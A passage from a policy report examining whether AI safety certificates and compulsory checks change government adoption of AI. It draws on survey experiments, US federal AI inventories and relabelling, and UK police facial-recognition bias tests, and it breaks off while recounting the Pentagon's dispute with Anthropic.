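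The managers read about duties that companies had or might soon have, but none of them saw evidence that an AI product was safe. The experiment therefore measured how people react when they expect requirements. A manager who reads that the government wants reports on AI does not learn whether a particular product is any good, and might buy that product after learning that it had passed a strict test.

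The results also don't show clearly how gates affect adoption. Planned adoption fell most among managers reminded of existing law, which had not changed and required no new approval. Those managers were probably worried about lawsuits, not about waiting. In the text closest to describing a real gate, healthcare managers read that the FDA wanted to approve AI products before sale and approve later changes to them. This lowered their planned adoption by only about 3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while the general law lowered it by about 18% in the same industry. Healthcare managers may be used to the FDA, whose approval is mainly a problem for companies that sell devices.

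Small firms, with revenue below $10 million, accounted for most of the overall fall. But the Algorithmic Accountability Act would mainly have covered firms with revenue of at least $50 million. So many of the managers who cut their plans after reading about it were probably reacting to a law that would not have applied to them. If so, governments could avoid some of the harm to adoption by making clear who is exempt.

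It is hard to say whether public managers would react the same way. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* measured intentions, not behaviour, as its researchers point out. A company manager can drop an AI project that looks legally risky and lose only the possible profit. Officials may have orders to use AI, as at the Pentagon, and they already buy under detailed rules, so news of one more rule might change their plans less, or more if they fear blame for breaking it. The managers answered in August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when many had probably used little AI themselves.

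### What happens when people see a label

Other researchers have come closer to testing the signal effect by showing people a certificate. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to use AI for a low-stakes purpose, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis. Participants then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services that independent auditors have checked against 35 criteria, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

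With a label, average willingness rose from 53 to 61 for high-stakes uses and from 72 to 76 for low-stakes ones. The larger rise for high-stakes uses fits the earlier theory that a certificate matters more when failure would do more harm. But average willingness was still lower for high-stakes uses with a label than for low-stakes uses without one.

The study's main weakness is that every participant saw the label. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Some participants could have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their second rating to match.

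de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. They ran three experiments with made-up AI systems, such as one that decides which job applicants get an interview, and measured people's intention to use them on a seven-point scale. In the first, with 128 people, a label raised the intention by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

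The third experiment is the most reliable, and its effects were the smallest. Its 846 participants roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, while most participants in the first two were young volunteers recruited through social media. The detailed label raised the intention to use AI by 0.55 points for music recommendations and by about 0.7 for job applications. The difference between those two increases could easily be chance. The researchers told the comparison group that their system had not received a label, which should if anything have made the effect larger.

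People who had seen a labelled system were also less willing to use a different system without a label. Some of the customers that labelled products gain may therefore come from unlabelled ones. For example, an agency might buy a certified chatbot instead of the uncertified one it would otherwise have bought, which would not change total adoption.

Participants in these experiments read that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system, but they saw no test results and could not tell how strict the check was. They still trusted the system more, so a lax certificate might have raised trust as much as a strict one.

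*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If a government introduces a certificate from an unfamiliar body, the certificate may not raise trust for years, until people have reason to trust the issuer.

### When choosing badly costs money

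*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would use AI systems when their pay depended on the choice, rather than just asking them. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin mark was cancerous, and earned £0.10 for every correct one. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems.

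Good systems were right 90% of the time. The rest were lemons, which either had a low accuracy score or had a high score but would perform badly on new cases because of poor training data. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw the accuracy scores and could use them to identify two thirds of the lemons. The table shows how much a careful participant could gain from seeing the scores.

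| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance of a lemon when choosing by name | Chance of a lemon among systems with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13% (1 of 8) |
| 6 | 60% | 33% (2 of 6) |
| 9 | 90% | 75% (3 of 4) |

Seeing the accuracy scores helped participants avoid lemons but didn't make them use AI more often. Participants who saw the scores earned clearly more when the pool contained three or six lemons. With nine, the scores made no clear difference to earnings, because most of the systems with high scores were still bad.

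Another group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They handed 58% of their decisions to AI, compared with about 33% in the other two groups that faced nine lemons. This is the best evidence from these experiments that proof of quality can increase the use of AI, because people were risking their own earnings. However, the group had only 30 members.

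Even people who knew the system would be right nine times out of ten kept 42% of the decisions for themselves, which cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned. They may have disliked depending on a machine or overrated their own judgement. Some officials would presumably also hold back from AI no matter how good the proof was.

People without information stayed in the market, unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, who leave it. When most systems were bad, people without information underestimated the number of bad ones and kept using AI when they would have done better alone. When most systems are bad, good information ought to reduce the use of AI among people who can't find a safe one.

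Like the accuracy scores, FedRAMP approval and many other real certificates cover only part of what a buyer needs to know. If agencies behave like Erlei's participants, such a certificate could help them choose better products without making them buy more. Counting only purchases would then miss the certificate's benefit. But an official buying for thousands of staff has far more at stake than the participants' ten pence, and has colleagues who can investigate the product.

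### What people think a certificate means

The British government's focus groups help explain why a label with so little information can work. In Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), the 35 participants took "certified" to mean that an official body had checked a product against set criteria and approved it. They compared AI certificates to the British Lion mark on eggs, and most felt no need to know how the checks worked.

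Some approvals, including FedRAMP's, fall far short of an official guarantee of safety, so people who read them as one may trust the product more than the evidence justifies. Similarly, the Swiss label didn't cover how often the AI was right, which some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted to know. Only 55% of the 302 people surveyed agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

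The focus groups wanted the issuer to have expertise in AI as well as independence from developers. They liked a "certified AI company" least, because they assumed it would be checking its own work. Some thought the government should have a role, while others doubted its competence. For healthcare, they preferred familiar bodies such as the NHS or the British Medical Association. Other people are less insistent on independence. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed views on whether developers or outsiders should do the certifying.

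Few people in the focus groups were reassured by the phrase "trusted third party", which the government used in the title of its assurance roadmap the following year. Participants couldn't tell whether it meant an independent body or a business, and one called it "a bit wishy-washy".

Certificates mattered least to participants when the risk was very low or very high. They were happy to unlock a phone with facial recognition without knowing who had tested it, and many of those less confident with technology would not trust even a certified self-driving car. This fits the prediction that a certificate mainly sways undecided people. It doesn't contradict the larger effect Scharowski found for high-stakes uses, which included medical diagnosis and loans, because the focus groups saw AI in healthcare as only a medium risk.

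Some participants also said they wouldn't trust a teacher who used a certified AI product, because teachers are too busy to check it properly. This matters for public institutions because citizens usually encounter government AI through a teacher, doctor or police officer, and a certificate for the software doesn't show whether that person will use it well.

### Does public trust make agencies adopt sooner?

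The British government argues that certificates would make the public trust AI more, and that organisations would then adopt it sooner because they would no longer fear a backlash. The label experiments give some support to the first claim, but nobody seems to have tested the second.

More trust affects adoption only if it changes somebody's decision. Suppose a city council drops any AI tool that more than half of its residents oppose, and a safety certificate lowers opposition by ten percentage points. If opposition falls from 55% to 45%, the council keeps a tool it would have dropped. If it falls from 35% to 25%, the council would have kept the tool anyway, and if it falls from 80% to 70%, the council still drops it.

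An experiment with officials could test the second step. Researchers could describe the same AI tool to 400 procurement officials and show a random half a good result from an independent test. Separately, they could randomly assign half the officials to see a poll in which most residents support the tool and half to see one in which most oppose it. If the favourable poll made officials more willing to buy even without the test result, public trust would matter in its own right. If only the test result made a difference, officials would be responding to evidence about the tool, and campaigns to reassure the public would do little to speed purchases.

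Existing research on public opinion doesn't answer this question. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people who trusted online government services were more supportive of public spending on digital technology. Support for spending could help an agency get money for AI, but it isn't the same as adoption.

It also matters what people trust. In a 2023 survey of Americans, Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI and the companies that make it were less keen to restrict its development. People who trusted the government were keener on restrictions. A respected public certifier might therefore make citizens more comfortable with AI and at the same time more supportive of strict rules for it. (The survey asked about slowing or banning advanced AI, not about whether agencies should use it.)

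General measures of trust can also hide large differences between uses. One study that Bullock and colleagues cite found that Japanese residents trusted AI more with waste collection than with support for parents. A city would learn very little about trust in either use from a national poll on trust in AI.

Trust can also follow adoption. People in the British focus groups trusted facial recognition on phones partly because well-known companies had already made it common. Many wanted to see other people use a high-risk product, such as a self-driving car, before trying it themselves. If countries with more trusting citizens have more AI in government, the AI may have come before the trust. And if seeing a system in use builds trust better than a certificate does, making agencies wait for certificates could delay the trust the certificates are supposed to create.

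Agencies often adopt AI without waiting for public approval. Most large US agencies deployed chatbots in 2025, and there is no sign that they first checked whether citizens approved. The public doesn't see much of that use, such as an official drafting a memo with AI. Public trust is more likely to affect when agencies adopt a system if citizens can see it and object to it, as with live facial recognition on British streets. A police force might well delay such a system for fear of protests or a lawsuit, and a credible test of its accuracy and bias could give the force a reason to go ahead.

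## What happened when governments made AI checks compulsory?

In March 2024 the US government ordered federal agencies to test and monitor their riskiest AI or stop using it. A new administration kept most of the requirements but moved the deadline to 3 April 2026. Agencies listed 69% more uses of AI in 2025 than in 2024, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the checks, because the growth came before the new deadline and more than a quarter of it came from a change in what NASA reports.

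### What the US rules require

The Biden administration set the first rules in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to complete a list of checks on each such use, or pause it until they had. They could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

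The Trump administration replaced these rules on 3 April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. Agencies had 365 days to document seven practices for each high-impact use:

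- testing before deployment, if necessary by sending the supplier's product questions and examining its answers;
- an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, data, costs and likely effects;
- monitoring for errors and harm after deployment;
- training for the staff who operate it;
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- human review and a chance to appeal for people whom its decisions harm;
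- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply, so the rules can block new uses as well as end existing ones. The 2025 list leaves out some duties from 2024, such as notifying people when AI leads to a decision against them.

Most of the evidence comes from the agency itself. Someone in the agency but outside the project must review the impact assessment, and another official then signs to accept the risk. These checks could still reassure a nervous official, but they lack the independence that Brundage and colleagues want from an outside audit.

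Agencies can avoid some or all of the checks in several ways, and the 2025 rules made two of them easier.

| Way to avoid or delay the checks | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a use on the official list of risky purposes isn't really high-risk | The agency's chief AI officer decides, after a documented risk assessment | Another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing |
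| Call the use a pilot | Exempt only for controlled testing or evaluating a product before buying it | Exempt if the pilot is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it |
| Waive a requirement | The chief AI officer decides and reports to OMB within 30 days | The same |
| Ask for more time | Up to one year | No extensions |

The chief AI officer's job is also to "champion" the agency's AI goals. An officer whose success depends on getting AI into use has a reason to decide that a check isn't needed. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar conflict of interest, because the firms they audited paid them.

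### What counts as high-impact?

OMB's 2025 list of purposes presumed to be high-impact includes diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency can still decide that a particular use isn't high-impact because the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Agencies made that decision for 110 uses in 2025, according to FedScoop. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

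The phrase was already in the 2024 rules, which required agencies to consider whether the AI's output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action". The 2025 rules made it easier for officials to act on that test because the chief AI officer no longer had to make the decision.

Agencies also apply the test inconsistently. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Wirtschafter, Brookings, 2026) compares two parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labelled uses as not high-impact when the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled similar uses as high-impact. Two offices in the Justice Department gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

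Some agencies have been too cautious. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact, including tools that help evaluate applicants. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies too often assumed the high-impact rules covered every use of AI in hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If Starr is right, agencies were avoiding tools because they wrongly thought the tools needed extra checks, which would be a gate effect caused by unclear rules. However, OPM wants agencies to use more AI in hiring, and it gave no figures on how many had held back.

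OPM argues that the AI isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

OPM's argument also depends on officials having time to review the output properly. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency exempts a tool from formal checks because staff review its output, and then loses those staff, it has neither the checks nor the review.

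### How fast did federal use of AI grow?

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and OMB combines the lists. The first total for 2024 was 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, according to FedScoop, and MeriTalk reported that agencies had flagged 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. The later total was 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, and OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* shows 351 of them as flagged.

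Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 3,611 AI uses for 2025, including 445 high-impact ones. It calculates growth of 105% from the first 2024 total. Growth from the later 2024 total is 69%.

| 2024 figure used | All uses in 2024 | Share under the strictest rules in 2024 | Growth of uses under the strictest rules | Growth of other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
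| First total | 1,757 | 12.9% | 96% | 107% |
| Later total | 2,133 | 16.5% | 27% | 78% |

The later total is more complete, so 69% is the better estimate of growth. It also implies that uses under the strictest rules grew much more slowly than the rest, with their share falling from 16.5% to 12.3%. A critic could take this as evidence that the rules hold adoption back.

But there is almost no gap if the first total is used. The two totals differ by 376 uses. Flagged uses make up a third of that difference (124), compared with about an eighth of the first list. Incomplete reporting can therefore greatly change the apparent effect of the rules, and the 2025 list may also be incomplete.

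NASA's figures distort the comparison further. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the amount of AI it used had seen no major change. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it hadn't previously reported. Without NASA, the government's total grew by 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186.

The fall in the share of high-impact uses, from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, is weak evidence that agencies moved towards safer uses of AI. NASA's research projects lower the overall share because NASA has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share was about 14%. If agencies had also applied the label to the 110 uses they exempted, it would have been about 17%, slightly higher than in 2024. This comparison isn't exact, because agencies could exempt uses in 2024 too.

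Following the same uses from one year to the next is more reliable. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight others gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The matching would have missed any use that an agency renamed.

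Even a perfect inventory wouldn't measure adoption directly. About 9% of the uses listed in 2025 had already ended. Of the uses for which agencies gave a status, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet reached deployment. One agency may list a tool several times for different offices while another lists it once. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't contribute to the inventory.

Reported AI use had also grown quickly under the first rules, from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024 across 11 agencies that GAO reviewed. The stricter Biden rules didn't stop agencies from planning and testing AI, but agencies had until December 2024 to finish the checks, so most of that growth probably came before the checks could have delayed much.

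### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

More than 85% of deployed high-impact AI uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. Agencies may still have done some checks on these uses, because Brookings counted a use as incomplete even if only one safeguard was "in process".

The 85% figure also almost certainly describes the position before the deadline. In April 2026, Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses. If those 90 had been counted as complete, there would have to be at least 600 deployed high-impact uses across government for 85% to be incomplete. Agencies had listed only 445, deployed or not.

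For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. Their responses and updated inventories varied widely.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Documented 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
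| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
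| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | No public update |

Veterans Affairs is the most informative case because it has so many AI uses. It withdrew or moved back four of about 94 deployed high-impact uses, or 4%. If the other 90 passed the checks, the rules removed very little AI that was already in service. But a completed inventory field doesn't prove that the department tested the AI thoroughly. Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 inventory gave less detail about how it protected veterans than the 2024 one. These figures also don't show how many projects staff delayed or abandoned because of the rules.

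Relabelling an AI system can be a legitimate correction. Copilot mostly helps staff to write and search, so the Energy Department may have been wrong to call it high-impact. If so, removing the label spares staff some unnecessary work. Outsiders need to see the agency's reasons to judge whether it was correcting a mistake or evading the checks.

The Department of Homeland Security often didn't explain changes to its AI inventory. It updated the inventory in July 2026, more than three months late, and filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. But according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its listed safeguards. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields for a licence-plate reader and changed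 its status from deployed to pilot, which can exempt it from the checks, although the reader had been operational since September 2025.

The department also retired some tools. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, which rated how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. Another, in use for only a few months, screened job applicants' CVs. The department didn't say whether the rules influenced either decision. Wirtschafter guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

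These changes make the inventories a poor record of when agencies adopted AI tools. The July update showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. A researcher relying on the January list would have dated its adoption at least seven months too late and might have blamed the rules for the delay. ICE would also appear to have partly withdrawn the licence-plate reader, even if officers were using it as before.

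Agencies rarely used formal waivers. In autumn 2025, 17 of 20 published compliance plans addressed waivers, but no agency reported approving one (FedScoop, *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). By April 2026, the Energy Department had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

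Easy requirements can be at most part of the reason there were few waivers, because missing information was so common. Waivers also take effort, since the chief AI officer has to justify each one with a risk assessment, report it to OMB and renew it every year. An official who wants to avoid the checks can do so more easily by arguing that the AI isn't a principal basis for a decision.

### Who enforces the rules?

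OMB's 2025 memorandum creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends mainly on OMB and the agencies themselves. Since April 2026, watchdogs have also put some pressure on agencies. They can criticise an agency and recommend changes, but they can't order it to switch off a system.

The Small Business Administration shows how little a missed requirement can slow a project. The agency was required to publish an AI inventory but published none from 2021 to 2024, and its first appeared in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. In September 2026 its inspector general found that it still had no process for identifying high-impact AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inventory also left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans.

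The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud-prevention pilot, and said in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. The inspector general considered the fraud-detection model high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB's list mentions detecting fraud. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but still has to carry them out.

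Cohn (2026) wrote in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that a report that same month had found the Internal Revenue Service was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal disclosure standards.

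Homeland Security has meanwhile given itself more room to make exceptions. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The directive does require each waiver to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so officials who comply will still have to renew waivers of OMB's requirements every year.

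### Why the growth figures can't settle the argument

Weak enforcement makes both the benefits and the costs of a rule hard to see. Suppose the full set of checks delays a high-impact use by eight months, but only 15% of uses go through all of them. The average delay is then only

0.15 × 8 = 1.2 months

High-impact uses grew by 27% in 2025. At that rate, without the delay, the government would have had about 11 more than the 445 it listed. Agencies removed the high-impact label from 32 uses that Brookings could match, so relabelling alone would hide a delay of this size. It would also hide the benefit if the full checks reassured officials enough to adopt AI eight months sooner, because the government would have gained only about 11 uses.

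Checks can have a signal effect only if officials see the results before they decide whether to adopt a system. Many agencies documented their safeguards after they had deployed the AI. Those documents may have helped protect the public, but they can't have persuaded anyone to adopt a system already in use.

A weakly enforced rule can still slow some agencies down. It may delay harmless tools, because cautious officials fear breaking it, without stopping bolder officials from deploying risky tools and filling in the form later. OPM's complaint about hiring tools fits the pattern of needless delay, and the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot may be a case of a risky tool deployed before the form was filled in.

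OPM's memo makes a better test possible. In August 2026 it removed most hiring tools from the high-impact category but kept other personnel decisions on OMB's list, such as performance management. If fear of the high-impact label had been holding agencies back, their use of AI should now grow faster in hiring than in performance management. OPM also urged agencies to adopt hiring tools, so researchers would have to ask agencies whether the exemption or the encouragement led them to do so.

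Veterans Affairs could provide evidence on how long the checks delay deployment. The 2025 inventory listed 215 high-impact AI uses at the department, and fewer than half were deployed as of April 2026. If the department recorded when each remaining use finished testing, received sign-off and went live, researchers could see how long the checks took and what else delayed the projects.

### Compulsory checks in Canada and New South Wales

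Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, avoids the argument over "principal basis" because it covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. It applies only to administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score places the system at one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels can decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

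The scoring offers a way to measure the gate effect. A system that scores 50% falls in the second level, while one that scores 51% falls in the third and faces stricter requirements, although the two are almost equally risky. If systems just above the line took much longer to launch than systems just below it, the stricter requirements would be the likely cause. However, departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so some might adjust their answers to stay below the line. A cluster of scores just under 51% would suggest this, much as the American relabelling suggests that some officials wanted to avoid the high-impact checks.

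New South Wales made its AI risk assessment compulsory for state agencies in 2022. It later let low-risk tools skip the 40-hour assessment and answer a short set of questions instead. This saves one person about a week of work, so if a proposal still waits three months for a committee, the agency will get its tool barely a week sooner. The government could measure the effect by comparing the time from proposal to first use before and after the change. That time should fall for low-risk tools and stay about the same for riskier ones, which still need the long assessment.

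## Do governments act on what safety tests find?

The American AI rules mostly required agencies to record that they had done a check, so their inventories reveal little about how officials react to a bad result. Two other cases are more informative. In 2024 British police leaders raised the threshold on a face-matching system after a laboratory found it biased, then reversed the change a month later because forces were getting too few leads. The US government bought AI from xAI soon after the company's chatbot had praised Hitler, while the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work even though Anthropic had passed the government's own security reviews. These cases show that a test result can change officials' minds and that practical or political demands can then outweigh it, but not how common such decisions are.

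### The 2023 test of live facial recognition

The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) describes two ways London's Metropolitan Police uses the technology. Live facial recognition compares people passing a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition compares a saved image, such as one from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with a gallery of custody photographs. In both cases the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

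The threshold also affects how many people from each group are wrongly flagged, because software may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups walk past a camera, and none of them is on the watchlist. At a low threshold, the system wrongly flags 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second. At a high threshold, it flags 3 and 1. The first group still faces three times the risk, but 4 innocent people have to explain themselves to an officer instead of 80. The high threshold also makes the difference between the groups harder to detect, because a gap of 3 to 1 could easily be chance, unlike a gap of 60 to 20.

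*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the National Physical Laboratory's test of the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, the live system made very few false matches at a threshold of 0.6 or above, with no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender. At lower thresholds, the differences were significant.

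Both sides could find support in this. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* stressed that police could choose settings with no significant difference between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test had confirmed significant race and sex biases, though it acknowledged the finding that settings could reduce them. The group opposed live facial recognition regardless of its accuracy. The police summary needs some caution because a test can miss a large difference in risk when errors are very rare, as the invented example shows.

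### Police use before and after the test

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. The Metropolitan Police ran trials from 2016 and started operational use in February 2020. Neither force had an independent test like the 2023 one when it started.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. After that, a force without evidence about bias risked losing in court. The laboratory's test therefore helped police meet a legal requirement as well as assess the software.

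According to Dadge's *Facial recognition policing*, the results came out on 5 April 2023. South Wales Police then announced that it would resume live facial recognition, and the Metropolitan Police used it at the King's coronation a month later. The Guardian counted at least 256 deployments of live facial recognition vans in 2024, up from 63 in 2023.

We would expect this if good results sped up adoption. But ministers were also encouraging forces to use the technology, and the police were publicising the arrests it led to. Deployments might have grown almost as fast without the test. Even if the test did speed up adoption, it may have done so by protecting forces from lawsuits rather than by persuading anyone that the software was fair. Police records from 2022 and 2023 could help separate these explanations, if they show which planned deployments were waiting for the results and whether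 lawyers or operational commanders had insisted on waiting.

### Bias in searches of stored photographs

The laboratory later tested the search system in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. Forces had been able to search these by face since 2014. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the Home Office commissioned the test so that forces could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal equality duty (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)).

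At the setting police used, the system found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person's photograph was in the gallery, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But when the right person wasn't in the gallery, the system wrongly suggested somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Biometric Update also reports significant differences by gender and age at a threshold of 0.8.

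UK police leaders learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, according to the news site DESIblitz. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for possible matches. According to the council's own papers, this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed this in December 2025, in a joint investigation with the Guardian.

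Those percentages don't show how many useful matches the higher threshold eliminated, because a possible match may be the wrong person. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing any suggestion. If 30 of those 42 had included the right person and 12 had not, the higher threshold would be worthwhile only if avoiding one false lead mattered more than losing two and a half good ones. If only 10 had included the right person, police would lose 10 good leads but avoid 32 false ones, and the higher threshold would be much easier to justify.

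The laboratory's low error rates suggest that many of the lost leads were genuine. But those rates may not hold for blurred CCTV images or for a gallery as large as the national database. Police could check by running searches at both thresholds on old cases where they now know who the suspect was, and counting the right and wrong suggestions for each group. They could then use those counts to choose a threshold.

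### What changed after the results became public

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, about 15 months after police leaders first heard of the bias. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025), whose members oversee police forces, said that police had used the system without adequate safeguards. It knew of no individual case of harm from the bias, but thought this was due more to luck than to design.

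In *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office replied that existing training and procedures protected the public, since trained staff check each suggestion before anyone acts on it. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue and expected the inspection to start by the end of March 2026.

While the finding was private, police leaders heard complaints from forces that had lost leads, but none from the public about bias. That fits the theory that officials respond to blame. A government that wants its agencies to act on test results would probably do better to publish them promptly. However, publication did not prompt the most important remedy, a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had already tested it by October, before the public knew about the bias in the old algorithm.

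The Home Office says the results will inform the new system's settings, staff training and rollout. Testing at this stage makes a bad result much easier to act on, because no detective yet relies on the system. The problems with the old database search and Microsoft's GCC High came to light when withdrawing either product would have disrupted its users.

The National Physical Laboratory tested both algorithms on images it had collected in 2022 for the study of the NEC software. In March 2026 it used the same images to test a live facial recognition system from Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026), so police can compare several suppliers on the same faces.

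### Why the Pentagon barred Anthropic

In the American case, a buyer objected to a supplier's terms. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which separates the undisputed facts from the contested claims.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude, running on other companies' cloud platforms, for FedRAMP High workloads and some sensitive military workloads. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July.

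That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the site that gives military staff access to AI models. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

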